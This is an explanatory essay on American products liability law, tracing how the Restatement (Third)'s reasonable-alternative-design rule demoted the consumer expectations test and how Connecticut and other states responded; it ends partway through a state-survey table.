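# How the Restatement (Third) of Products Liability reduced the consumer expectations test to one factor

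## How the consumer expectations test judges a design

Products liability is the branch of American law that lets people recover money from the makers and sellers of products that injured them. Many of its hardest cases concern products that were made exactly as intended and still hurt someone, so courts need a standard for judging the design itself. From the 1960s the usual standard was the consumer expectations test, based on the safety an ordinary consumer would expect. In 1997 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, approved a new summary of the law that made the availability of a safer design the main question and reduced consumer expectations to one consideration among several. Some states adopted this approach and others refused. Anyone who sues over an AI system as a defective product would face the same disagreement.

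The Institute calls its summaries Restatements. Each one organises part of the common law, which judges build up case by case, into numbered rules with comments. Reporters write the drafts, and the members vote on them at an annual meeting. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. Toke (1996) reports in *Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American Products Liability Law* that thirty-seven states and the District of Columbia had adopted the approach of section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts by the late 1980s. The consumer expectations test comes from section 402A, which dates from 1965.

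### Liability without carelessness

Courts once let injured consumers sue only a seller with whom they had a contract, which ruled out most claims against distant manufacturers. Where courts dropped that requirement, as New York's did in 1916, consumers still had to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and the manufacturer often held the evidence. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces the solution to Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Traynor argued that manufacturers should answer for defective products whether or not they were careless, because they are better able to foresee and remove hazards. A majority of the court adopted this view in 1963.

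Section 402A spread strict liability to most of the country. It makes anyone in the business of selling a product liable for the physical harm the product causes if it is sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", so proof of diligent engineering and inspection is no defence. The seller is also liable to people who never bought anything from it.

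The plaintiff must still prove five elements, which the Connecticut Supreme Court listed in *Barbara A. Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2016): the defendant was in the business of selling the product; the product was in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user; the defect caused the injury; the defect existed at the time of sale; and the product reached the user without substantial change. Most of the argument about design concerns the second element, and what it requires depends on the kind of defect.

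In November 1988, David Mettinger, an assistant manager at a convenience store, slipped while going to empty a trash can and put out his right hand to steady himself. His hand landed on the spinning blade of a deli slicer, which cut three fingers to the bone. The blade guard was off, and the slicer had no interlock, a device that would have stopped the motor once someone removed the guard. A jury awarded Mettinger $350,000 against the distributor. In *David Mettinger v. W.W. Lowensten, Inc., et al* (1996), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the finding that the slicer was defective.

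The missing interlock was a design defect because every slicer built to that plan lacked one. If the plan had included an interlock and one machine had left the factory with the switch wired wrongly, that machine would have had a manufacturing defect. Mettinger also alleged a warning defect, claiming that the distributor had not supplied labels or manuals that adequately warned users of the danger. The manual even recommended cleaning the blade while it turned. The jury agreed that the warnings were inadequate but found that this had not caused the injury.

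Section 402A does not distinguish between these kinds of defect. Comment i, one of the notes attached to the section, defines any product as "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than "would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer" who buys it with the knowledge common in the community. The comment explains that good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk, nor is good tobacco because smoking may be harmful, nor good butter because it may clog the arteries. But whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil and butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil are unreasonably dangerous, and tobacco containing something like marijuana may be.

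In each pair the bad product is a spoiled or adulterated version of a good one. These examples reflect the history of products liability, which the Connecticut Supreme Court says had concentrated on manufacturing defects, particularly in food. The court quotes one commentator's finding that none of the cases cited in support of section 402A discussed design. The drafters wrote their definition for products such as bad butter, but courts later had to use it to judge the design of machines.

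### How a court applies the test

The judge first decides whether ordinary users can form safety expectations about the product and the accident. If they can, the plaintiff's burden is fairly light. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Mallory Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the plaintiff generally need only offer evidence of how they used the product, how the injury happened, and which objective features of the product bear on its safety. The jurors then use their own sense of what an ordinary consumer would expect to decide whether the product fell short.

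The consumer expectations test often requires no expert testimony. In a 1982 California case, a bus passenger who was thrown from her seat on a sharp turn sued the manufacturer because there was no grab bar within reach. Her own testimony and photographs of the interior were enough for the case to go to a jury, since jurors know what it is like to ride a bus. In 1994 the same court went further and held that when the minimum safety of a product is common knowledge, neither side may call experts to testify about what consumers should expect, and the manufacturer may not use expert evidence to argue that the design's benefits justified its risks. Experts may still testify about what caused the injury. They may also be able to describe what users of a specialised machine actually expect, if the jury is unfamiliar with those users' experience.

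New Jersey judges explain the test to jurors with the example of a bicycle. The bicycle is defective if its design means the brakes cannot hold where a rider would reasonably expect them to, and jurors do not need to hear about engineering trade-offs. The New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), a model instruction for trial judges, limits this approach to "rare cases" in which the defect is obvious.

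Mettinger's slicer was one of them. The distributor objected that the trial judge should have had the jury weigh the slicer's risks against its usefulness. The Appellate Division disagreed, because no evidence about cost, feasibility or function tended to justify leaving out the interlock. Users have to clean a slicer's blade frequently, so the danger arose in ordinary use. The state's model instructions still give the slicer as an example of a product that fits the test. But the reasoning is a little odd, since the judges could treat the defect as self-evident only because both sides' experts had already agreed that an interlock would have added no significant cost. This means some weighing of costs and benefits had taken place before anyone considered what consumers expect.

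### Where the test breaks down

Jurors can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the faulty product with others from the same line or with the manufacturer's own drawings. These comparisons don't help in a design case, because the plaintiff is challenging the design itself and every unit has the same fault. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California recognized that a manufacturer could exploit this by arguing that its product must have met expectations because it was identical to others the consumer already knew.

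Consumers may also have no expectations about how safe a design should be. Drivers expect the brakes to work when they leave the dealership, but they have no view on how far a front wheel should travel backwards in an angled collision. The torts scholar John Wade, whom the California court quoted, said the consumer "would have no idea how safe the product could be made". The same problem arises with new products, which nobody has used long enough to form specific expectations, and with obscure products that have few users.

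An obvious danger may defeat a claim under the test, however cheaply the maker could have removed it, because liability depends on a danger greater than the consumer contemplated. Everyone knows that a spinning blade cuts, so on a literal reading of comment i Mettinger might well have lost. A treatise quoted by the Connecticut Supreme Court found that courts used the test most often to deny recovery where the design hazard was obvious, although lawyers had long regarded it as friendly to plaintiffs. New Jersey's legislature kept a narrower version of the obvious-danger defence. *5.40D-1 Design Defect* (New Jersey Courts, 1999) explains that a knife is not defective for being sharp, but that the defence does not cover workplace equipment, or dangers that the maker could feasibly eliminate without making the product less useful.

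Finally, what people expect depends on what they have been sold before. When Mettinger's employer bought its slicer in 1980, no food slicer had an interlock triggered by removing the guard, although other industries had used interlocks for many years. The manufacturer introduced a model with one in 1984, though the relevant technology had not changed since 1980. Someone who had used only the older slicers had little reason to expect the device. A rule meant to protect consumers can thus let an industry lower the standard by which juries judge it by holding back a cheap safety feature.

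### The rival test, and California's use of both

Courts could also use the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In *Barker*, the California court named five considerations for the jury: how grave the danger is, how likely it is to occur, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. The slicer easily fails this test because the injury was severe and foreseeable, and an inexpensive interlock was available that would not have impaired the machine's function.

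Other designs are harder to judge. Moving a car's fuel tank away from the rear bumper might prevent one explosion but create a greater risk in more common accidents. Jurors can account for that tradeoff if they weigh risks and benefits, but not if they ask only what drivers expect. Weighing risks and benefits usually requires help from engineers, whom an injured plaintiff may not be able to afford.

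Critics made the more basic objection that weighing a design's risks and benefits amounts to asking whether the manufacturer chose carelessly, and so brings back negligence under another name. The California court replied that the jury judges the product with hindsight, and that a manufacturer who took every reasonable precaution can still lose. By 1992 the highest courts of Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, New Hampshire and Texas had also adopted some form of the risk-benefit test, several of them alongside consumer expectations. The Institute's drafters were taking a side in an existing dispute when they later built section 2(b) of the new Restatement around a reasonable alternative design.

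*Barker* arose from a construction site accident in 1970. Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader that weighed about 17,000 pounds. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted to him to jump, and falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts, among other things. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience. The trial judge told the jury that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the defendants.

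The Supreme Court of California reversed and gave plaintiffs two independent ways to prove a design defective. A plaintiff could show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Alternatively, the plaintiff could show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court put that burden on the manufacturer because the manufacturer had most of the technical evidence. The court thought section 402A had wrongly treated consumer expectations as a "ceiling" on responsibility rather than a "floor".

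Plaintiffs hurt by an obvious hazard, or by a bad practice common to a whole industry, could now use the risk-utility test instead, which solved much of the problem. But this did not help jurors who had no idea what to expect of a product and whose instructions still let them decide by consumer expectations. Lower courts disagreed about such cases. One approved the consumer expectations test for a loading-dock plate that suddenly flew apart, reasoning that even a juror who had never seen such a plate would know that it should not do that. Another doubted that an ordinary consumer would know what to expect of a commercial cotton picker.

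The Supreme Court of California took up the problem in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with a skidding car. The bracket holding the left front wheel tore loose, the wheel collapsed backwards into the floor beneath her feet, and both her ankles broke. Experts argued over welds, frame design and the angle of impact, and General Motors maintained that the crash alone had caused the injuries. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find a defect under either test, and they awarded Soule $1.65 million.

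General Motors asked the court to abolish the consumer expectations test. It argued that the test was undefinable and subjective, and that it let jurors focus on a single accident when a designer has to provide for all of them. The court declined. It reasoned that people have legitimate minimum expectations, such as that a car will not explode while idling at a stoplight or roll over and catch fire in a two-mile-per-hour collision. But the court reserved the test for cases in which users' everyday experience supports the conclusion that the design violated minimum safety assumptions. In every other case, the jury must weigh risks and benefits. Soule's case was one of those, so the instruction on consumer expectations was an error. She still kept her award, because nearly all the evidence on design had concerned risks and benefits and the jury had very probably decided on that basis.

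The court refused to exclude complex products from the consumer expectations test, since even a complicated machine can fail in a way that anyone would recognise as wrong. That is sensible, but it means judges must decide case by case whether the test applies, and they do not always agree. One California appellate court applied it to an airbag that deployed in a low-impact collision, while another refused to apply it in a case involving an airbag and the same kind of collision.

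A plaintiff who chooses the wrong test can lose the case. In 2018 Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in a Tesla Model X that she had bought four days earlier. Her two-year-old son climbed in through an open door, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She gave up the risk-utility test before trial and relied on the consumer expectations test alone. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but dismissed the case. The California Court of Appeal affirmed in March 2026. The judges conceded that Americans may well expect that a toddler cannot drive off in the family car, but they reasoned that nearly every product injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product would have a design defect.

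## How section 2(b) replaced the test with proof of an alternative design

Under the Institute's new rule, Mallory Harcourt would have had to show how Tesla could have designed the car differently. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". Law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski drafted the rule after the Institute appointed them reporters in 1992.

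### What the plaintiff has to prove

Under section 2(b), the plaintiff must show that the seller could have foreseen the risk. Under section 402A, some courts judged designs using knowledge that emerged only after the sale. If a model of tyre turned out to burst at high speed, those courts would treat the manufacturer as if it had known, even if nobody could have known at the time of sale. Cupp and Polage (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Strict Products Liability Versus Negligence*, use this example and doubt that the difference between the two approaches often matters. The law already expects a manufacturer to know what an expert in its industry would know, and an expert could predict most mechanical failures. Unforeseeable risks mainly involve drugs and toxic substances such as asbestos.

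The plaintiff must also identify a different design that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. Comment f lists factors for deciding whether the alternative was reasonable, including the size and probability of the risk, the warnings supplied, and the alternative's effects on production cost, durability, repair and appearance. The jury may also consider whether consumers would lose a choice they value. If the manufacturer already used the best design available at the time, the plaintiff will usually lose.

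Finally, the omission of the alternative design must make the product not reasonably safe. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, denies that this is a separate requirement, because nobody can weigh a design's risks and benefits without comparing it to another design. But jurors may find the alternative reasonable and still think the original was safe enough.

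### A worked example

In this invented example, a manufacturer sells 10,000 metal presses without guards. Over their working lives, the presses crush 40 operators' hands, at an average cost of $150,000 per injury. A guard would cost $200 per press and prevent 30 of these injuries. A sensor that stops the press when it detects a hand would cost another $400 per press and prevent five of the remaining ten.

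| Design | Safety cost per press | Injury cost per press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Guard | $200 | $150 | $350 |
| Guard and sensor | $600 | $75 | $675 |

The guard costs $200 and lowers the probability of a $150,000 injury by 0.3 percentage points, which saves $450 on average. A press without one is therefore defective unless the guard has some serious drawback. The sensor costs $400 and saves only $75, so an operator hurt by a guarded press can't win by proposing it. This is the negligence formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

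Suppose each press is worth $5,000 to its owner beyond its price. Even without a guard, its benefits far exceed the $600 in injuries, but this doesn't help the manufacturer, because the relevant comparison is with a guarded press. The same requirement can also defeat a plaintiff's claim. If the press were worth only $300 to its owner and no safety device could work on it, it would do more harm than good, yet an injured operator would normally lose because there was no alternative design. The reporters, Twerski and Henderson, call the comparison between two designs "marginal" and the comparison between the product and no product "aggregative". In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), they explain that they wrote section 2(b) to require the marginal comparison.

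Real cases are messier, since it is usually hard to know how many injuries an alternative would have prevented.

### What remains of consumer expectations

Under comment g, consumer expectations are not "an independent standard" for judging a design, but comment f includes them among the factors, including any that the seller's marketing created. They matter partly because people's beliefs about a product affect how they use it. For example, if advertisements show a ladder holding two people, more buyers will climb it in pairs, and falls will become more likely. In a close case, that added risk could decide whether the manufacturer should have chosen a stronger design.

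Disappointed consumer expectations are not enough on their own to prove that a design is defective. James Mikolajczyk was driving a 1996 Ford Escort when a drunk driver hit it from behind at high speed. His seat collapsed backwards and his head struck the back seat, causing a fatal brain injury. The Supreme Court of Illinois accepted that an ordinary consumer would probably expect a seat not to collapse like this. But Ford had evidence that a seat that gives way is safer overall across different kinds of collision. In 2008 the court ordered a new trial because the jury had received instructions only on consumer expectations. It declined to adopt section 2(b) itself, but it told the trial court to use the factors in comment f.

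Meeting consumer expectations is not a complete defence either. Even if David Mettinger's slicer was as safe as its users expected, he could have won under section 2(b) by pointing to the missing interlock. Section 2(b) is therefore more favourable than comment i to plaintiffs hurt by an obvious hazard.

### When the plaintiff needs no alternative

Section 3 lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself when a product fails in a way that ordinarily results from a defect. If a car's steering fails as the buyer drives out of the dealership, the buyer does not have to show whether the design or the assembly was at fault. No manufacturer could defend a design that made the steering fail. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, accept that consumer expectations can serve as a test on their own in malfunction cases like this.

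Under section 4, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the law aims to reduce. The manufacturer may still escape liability if the law is unclear or conflicts with another safety law.

Consumer expectations also still matter for food and used goods. Under section 7, an ingredient that makes food harmful is a defect if a reasonable consumer would not expect the food to contain it. Under section 8, a dealer in used goods can be liable for a manufacturing defect or a malfunction if the dealer's marketing would lead a reasonable buyer to expect no greater risk than from a new product.

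Under comment e, a court might hold a seller liable without proof of an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning that it has very little social value and is very dangerous. The comment's example is a novelty cigar that explodes and burns the smoker's face. A cigar that didn't explode would be safer, but it wouldn't work as a practical joke. After reviewing comment e and sections 3 and 4, the Connecticut Supreme Court concluded in *Bifolck v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2016) that section 2(b) was meant to govern "all but the rarest cases".

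### Why the reporters chose this rule

Twerski and Henderson think consumer expectations suit the cases they believe the drafters of section 402A had in mind, namely manufacturing defects and designs that malfunction. The test became a problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when more juries began to hear cases about products that had worked as intended and still injured someone. The reporters argue that jurors applying the test in those cases rely on their own experience instead of the evidence, and could hold a manufacturer liable even if no cost-effective change would have prevented the accident. The reporters call this liability based on "the jury's whim".

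They also feared that the test would move the law towards making manufacturers pay for every injury their products cause. They considered such a system unworkable because most accidents have many causes, so courts could not use causation alone to decide which claims to accept. Insurers would struggle too, because users who could count on compensation would have less reason to be careful.

The reporters also believed they were describing what courts already did. Judges spoke of strict liability but usually decided design cases by asking whether the manufacturer had made a reasonable choice. William Dreier, a New Jersey appellate judge, had reached the same view from experience. In Dreier (1997), *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, he recalls that he stopped telling juries that strict liability and negligence differed in design cases, because both required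 jurors to look "through the eyes of the reasonable manufacturer".

Green disputes part of this history. He argues that the drafters of section 402A cared about how a product performed rather than about types of defect, so a gun that fired without anyone touching the trigger was defective whatever the source of the fault. He agrees with the reporters, however, that nobody meant section 402A to settle how much safety a manufacturer should build in. Manufacturers could prevent almost all of the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads by building cars like tanks, but a jury can't use consumer expectations to decide how much safety to require.

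### Does the rule restore negligence?

Many critics thought the reporters had gone well beyond describing the law. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected to their appointment, as Toke (1996) notes in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, and Henderson agreed that it was fair to view his earlier writing as "pro-defendant material". His sympathies help explain why the argument became so bitter, though they don't show that the rule is wrong.

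The law professors Ellen Wertheimer and Frank Vandall argued that section 2(b) abandoned the strict liability that section 402A had promised. They were right about what the rule does. Green, who defends it, says it "reflects a negligence balancing", and the reporters agree. But the reporters kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule and put them in the comments, partly because they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability" and expected judges attached to strict liability to reject the rule if it used those words.

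Plaintiffs lose less in practice than this suggests. Shops and distributors remain liable for defective designs they had no part in choosing, so the distributor of Mettinger's slicer would still have to pay. A small manufacturer may also be liable for omitting a safety device common in its industry, even if it lacked the resources to develop one. Plaintiffs lose most when a product disappointed their reasonable expectations but they cannot identify a better design.

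The Restatement lets plaintiffs call a design claim negligence or strict liability, though not both, and calls the choice a "rhetorical preference". The name might still affect the jury. To test this, Cupp and Polage showed 306 people who had just finished jury duty in two California counties one of five videos about the same imaginary case. Fred Jones leaves a lawn mower running to help a child who has fallen off her bicycle. He slips on wet grass, and the blade cuts off much of his thumb and part of a finger. A clutch that stopped the motor when he let go would have added $3 to the mower's $150 price.

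Two groups of jurors heard the facts, the lawyers' arguments and the judge's instructions. Both sets of instructions used the section 2(b) test, with consumer expectations as one factor, but the claim was labeled strict liability in one and negligence in the other. Of the 58 jurors who heard the strict liability version, 26% would have awarded Jones money, compared with 38% of the 47 who heard the negligence version. Among those who would have awarded money, the average award for pain and suffering was $27,571 under strict liability and $49,750 under negligence.

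This is only weak evidence that negligence language helps plaintiffs. The difference between 26% and 38% was not statistically significant, the average awards are based on only about 15 and 18 people, and the jurors did not deliberate. When other groups heard the instructions without the lawyers' arguments, the order reversed, with 49% awarding money under strict liability and 44% under negligence. The experiment also gives little support to the reporters' earlier suggestion that juries might occasionally be harder on manufacturers under strict liability.

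The results also raise doubts about how jurors apply section 2(b). The manufacturer had sold about 500,000 mowers without the clutch, and about 500 people had suffered injuries that it would have prevented. If each had medical bills as large as Jones's $25,000, a $3 clutch would have saved $25 in medical bills per mower. Yet no group had a majority in his favour. Among jurors who heard the full case and refused to pay him, more than half agreed that the clutch was a reasonable alternative design. Perhaps they thought the mower was reasonably safe without it, which the rule allows them to find. But votes across the five groups also closely matched jurors' personal feelings about whether Jones deserved money. Requiring an alternative design may keep weak cases away from juries without making jurors rely much less on intuition in the remaining cases.

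### The cost of suing

Plaintiffs who must propose a design find it harder to avoid the expense of hiring engineers, already a drawback of the risk-utility test. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015), an article for defence lawyers, describes a Mississippi man who dropped a handgun with its safety off and shot himself in the leg. His expert stated that the industry expects people to drop guns and that a dropped gun should not fire. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2006 because the expert had not proposed a feasible alternative, which a Mississippi statute requires. Some courts may even demand drawings or a prototype.

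A proposed alternative design can also fail because it is too vague. In a 2013 Colorado case about a snowboarder's helmet, an expert testified that the shell could have been harder and the liner softer. The judge ruled for the manufacturer, largely because the expert had not specified a combination of materials that would have prevented or reduced the injury.

The reporters answer that plaintiffs need this evidence anyway, because a manufacturer will bring its own engineers to defend the design. That is a good reply when the injuries are serious enough to justify an expensive trial. It is weaker when the claim is small, because the plaintiff's lawyer has to pay for an expert before knowing whether the case is worth bringing. And in the dropped handgun case, ordinary people plausibly do know what to expect.

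### Products that nobody can make safer

Section 2(b) generally protects a dangerous product if no safer version is available, as the reporters intended. For example, taking the alcohol out of whiskey would make it safer but destroy its appeal to everyone who drinks it responsibly. The reporters believe legislatures should decide whether to ban such products. Toke reports that courts had accepted liability for an entire category of product only three times, and that legislatures overrode them each time.

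Supporters of category liability reply that some consumers can't properly judge extreme risks. They argue that makers of very dangerous products should pay for the injuries and pass the cost on in higher prices, which would also discourage sales. Dreier, who otherwise supported section 2(b), acknowledged that the draft might not deal adequately with egregiously unsafe or nearly useless products that have no safer design.

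Comment e was the Institute's concession to this concern. It grew out of an amendment that a plaintiffs' lawyer proposed and the members adopted in 1994. Toke wanted the Institute to delete the comment, fearing lawsuits against cigarettes, handguns, trampolines and above-ground swimming pools. The reporters later admitted that they had included it under "significant pressure" and drafted it narrowly, hoping to neutralize the idea. By 2009 no court had used it to impose liability on a whole category of products, and the Iowa Supreme Court had refused to apply it to a trampoline.

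But the line between a design and a product category isn't always clear. In 2008 a New York appellate court rejected a claim that ordinary cigarettes were defective because the manufacturers could have sold "light" ones with less tar and nicotine. The court reasoned that light cigarettes are not a substitute for regular ones, so holding the manufacturers liable would condemn a whole category of product. If the court had defined the product simply as a cigarette, the light version could have counted as an alternative design.

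## How Connecticut and other states responded

Connecticut's highest court declined to adopt the alternative design rule once in 1997 and twice in 2016. Over the same period, though, it moved most design cases away from the consumer expectations test, so the state ended up closer to section 2(b) than one would expect from those refusals.

### Potter and the modified test

From the mid-1960s until 1987, workers at the Electric Boat shipyard in Groton smoothed welds with air-powered grinding and chipping tools. The vibration permanently damaged the nerves and blood vessels in some workers' hands. Their fingers turned white and went numb, their grip weakened, and they had to give up the work. They sued three tool manufacturers, and a jury awarded them damages for defective design.

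The manufacturers argued on appeal that the workers should have had to prove a feasible alternative design, as a 1995 draft of section 2(b) required. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co*, Katz (1997) rejected this argument for the Connecticut court shortly before the Institute approved the final text. The workers had good evidence of safer designs. One engineer had cut the vibration of another company's grinder by two thirds, using rubber mounts and a weight in the lighter handle. A second had reduced the vibration of the defendants' own grinders by 35% to 60% with foam rubber and a metal sleeve. The ruling therefore mattered mostly for future plaintiffs who had no such evidence.

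Katz found that most states did not absolutely require an alternative design. She also objected that the rule would force plaintiffs to hire experts even when jurors could infer a defect from the accident itself, and that it would defeat claims over unreasonably dangerous products that could not be made safer. The first objection has less force against the final Restatement, because section 3 lets jurors infer a defect from a malfunction. The second reflects a real disagreement, since the reporters meant to protect most such products from liability.

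But Katz also accepted that consumers may have no idea how safe a complex product should be, so the existing test could defeat valid claims too. The court therefore adopted the modified consumer expectation test, in which jurors weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and then ask whether a reasonable consumer would consider the design unreasonably dangerous. The factors they may consider largely match those in California's *Barker* decision, such as the severity of the danger and the cost of a safer design. Connecticut added the product's usefulness and whether the maker could spread the cost of injuries by raising the price.

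The plaintiff "may, rather than must, prove" an alternative design. The factor about price, which has nothing to do with how safe the product could have been, comes from an old argument for strict liability, that a manufacturer can pass the cost of injuries on to all its customers while an injured person has to bear it alone.

The original test, now called the ordinary consumer expectation test, remained available when everyday experience was enough to show that a product did not meet minimum safety expectations. The court held that the shipyard workers had enough evidence to win even under this test, which is surprising because few people know how much a grinder should vibrate. But the court overturned their award and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly required the manufacturers to prove that the shipyard's alterations to the tools had caused the injuries.

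### Izzarelli and the cigarette designed for addiction

*Potter* did not make clear when each test applied. Some federal judges confined the modified test to complex products, while another called that a misreading. The state's highest court did not settle the question for almost two decades.

Barbara Izzarelli began smoking in the early 1970s, when she was about twelve, and eventually smoked two to three packs of Salem cigarettes a day. In 1996, at thirty-six, she learned that she had laryngeal cancer, and surgeons removed her larynx. She sued the manufacturer, R.J. Reynolds, over the cigarettes' design.

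Reynolds was concerned that almost half of Salem's customers smoked no more than fifteen cigarettes a day. Jurors could find from the trial evidence that Reynolds changed the cigarette's design in response. It added ammonia compounds, which turn nicotine into a form that reaches the brain faster. It also reduced the nicotine that each cigarette delivered, from 3.1 milligrams in 1956 to 1.3 milligrams by the early 1970s. A smoker needs at least five to eight milligrams of nicotine a day to stay addicted, which means about two or three of the old cigarettes or four to six of the new ones. Customers who smoked more also inhaled more tar and therefore more carcinogens. Each Salem contained 15 to 19 milligrams of tar, although Reynolds could make cigarettes with one milligram or less.

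The jury held Reynolds 58% responsible and Izzarelli 42%. The judge therefore reduced her compensatory damages from $13,762,500 to $7,982,250. Reynolds appealed, relying on comment i's example of good tobacco. The federal appeals court asked Connecticut's highest court whether the comment ruled out her claim.

In May 2016 the Connecticut Supreme Court answered that it did not. The modified test was now the state's primary test, and the ordinary test applied only when a product fell below the minimum level of safety that consumers take for granted. Cigarettes that cause cancer meet that minimum, at least for people who started smoking after warning labels became compulsory. Izzarelli could therefore rely only on the modified test, which treats the obviousness of a danger as one factor among many. The judges noted the irony of a tobacco company arguing that everyone had known the dangers of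 smoking after its industry had disputed them for decades.

Reynolds wanted the court to keep the modified test for complex products. The judges replied that a cigarette could count as complex, because it had hundreds of ingredients, or as simple, because it just delivered nicotine. They also thought that protecting manufacturers from claims over known dangers would remove a reason to make products safer. Such protection would fit badly with a 1979 Connecticut statute, under which a plaintiff's own fault reduces the damages but never bars the claim. The argument from the statute is strong, because it would be odd to bar Izzarelli's claim merely because she knew smoking was dangerous when her careless smoking only reduced her damages by 42%.

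Reynolds also warned that juries could use the modified test to ban cigarettes. The court considered this too speculative, because judges can overturn extreme verdicts. The trial judge had also told jurors that a cigarette isn't defective merely because tobacco naturally contains nicotine and carcinogens.

In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, two of the six justices agreed that Izzarelli's claim could proceed but wanted to replace both Connecticut tests with the Restatement (Third). Writing for the two, Zarella argued that jurors in a design case can't rely on the maker's own specifications, so they have no "objective basis" for condemning an entire product line unless the plaintiff offers an alternative design. Zarella added that the final Restatement had answered the objections in *Potter* because it includes exceptions and does not always require expert testimony.

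The majority declined to consider the new rule, mainly because neither side had asked for it at trial. Izzarelli had offered evidence of a safer cigarette, but the jury could have found for her without believing it.

### Bifolck and the second refusal

The court took up Zarella's proposal the same year. When it decided Izzarelli's case, it ordered the parties in another cigarette case to argue whether Connecticut should adopt the Restatement (Third). Vincent Bifolck was suing Philip Morris over the Marlboro and Marlboro Light cigarettes smoked by his wife, Jeanette, who had died of lung cancer at forty-two. The case had not yet gone to trial, so a change in the law would not overturn a verdict.

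In December 2016, the Connecticut Supreme Court declined to adopt the new rule "at this time." Connecticut had followed section 402A for more than fifty years, and nobody had shown the court a case in which jurors struggled with the state's tests or reached a bizarre result. A business association had drafted a bill in 1996 to put the Institute's draft definition into Connecticut law, but the bill died in committee. The court left room for the legislature to act or for a later case to show that the existing tests had failed.

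The judges answered Zarella's main point by calling the demand for an objective comparison circular, because it assumed that a product "cannot be unsafe unless it can be made safer". Jurors need an alternative to decide whether the maker could have done better, but they can decide whether a product's risks exceed its usefulness by looking at the product alone. Jurors in ordinary negligence cases already weigh risks against benefits in this way. The judges' reply shows that jurors can do this, but not that they do it consistently.

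The court also objected to making plaintiffs prove that the harm was foreseeable. Some plaintiffs would need experts to establish what scientists knew when the manufacturer made the product. If a consumer could not guard against a danger and the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, the court preferred that the manufacturer bear the loss.

The judges also worried that section 2(b) might protect novel products that have no alternative design, even if they could cause death or serious injury. This concern is somewhat overstated, since a plaintiff may propose a safety feature that no manufacturer has used, such as the interlock for food slicers in 1980. But if a product is so new that engineers do not yet know how to make it safer, the first people it injures would usually lose under section 2(b).

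After refusing the new rule, the court renamed its existing tests, whose names it called "at best unhelpful and at worst misleading". It renamed the modified test the risk-utility test and the ordinary test the consumer expectation test. The court then divided the risk-utility test into two routes, and a plaintiff may use either or both.

Under one route, the plaintiff proves a reasonable alternative design. To reach a jury, the plaintiff has to show only that the alternative was technically and economically feasible and would have reduced or avoided the harm. The plaintiff does not have to prove the alternative's exact cost.

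Under the other, the plaintiff needs no alternative design but must show that the design is manifestly unreasonable, meaning that its risks so clearly exceed its usefulness that a reasonable consumer who knew about both would not buy it. The wording resembles comment e, but Connecticut does not limit the idea to products with little social value. The more useful the product, the greater the risk must be. The metal press described earlier was worth $300 to its owner, caused $600 in injuries and could not be fitted with any safety device. An injured operator would normally lose under section 2(b), but in Connecticut could ask a jury to find the press manifestly unreasonable.

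The consumer expectation test now has a small role in Connecticut. A plaintiff can use it when a product malfunctions, violates a safety law or fails to meet the seller's express promises. The Connecticut Supreme Court left room for other uses but said it knew of none. Sections 3 and 4 of the Restatement (Third) already cover malfunctions and violations of safety law. The court also borrowed comment f's wording when it listed consumer expectations among the factors for a manifestly unreasonable design.

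Connecticut kept strict liability but made consumer expectations secondary. Unlike section 2(b), its law still does not require plaintiffs to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and they can win without showing an alternative design even if the product is fairly useful.

### The national picture

Courts in other states also declined to adopt the Restatement (Third)'s approach. In *Tincher* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court kept section 402A, preferring to let plaintiffs fit their arguments to the facts rather than meet what it called an "evidence-bound standard of proof". In *Aubin* (2015), Florida's supreme court found the new approach inconsistent with the reasons for adopting strict liability. Wisconsin's highest court had also refused to adopt it in 2001, but the state's legislature later overrode that decision.

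Clune surveyed all fifty states and the District of Columbia in 2024 and found no consensus. The groups below follow that survey.

| Approach to design defects | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Classic consumer expectations test | 7 | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Consumer expectations, but an alternative design is required | 6 | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
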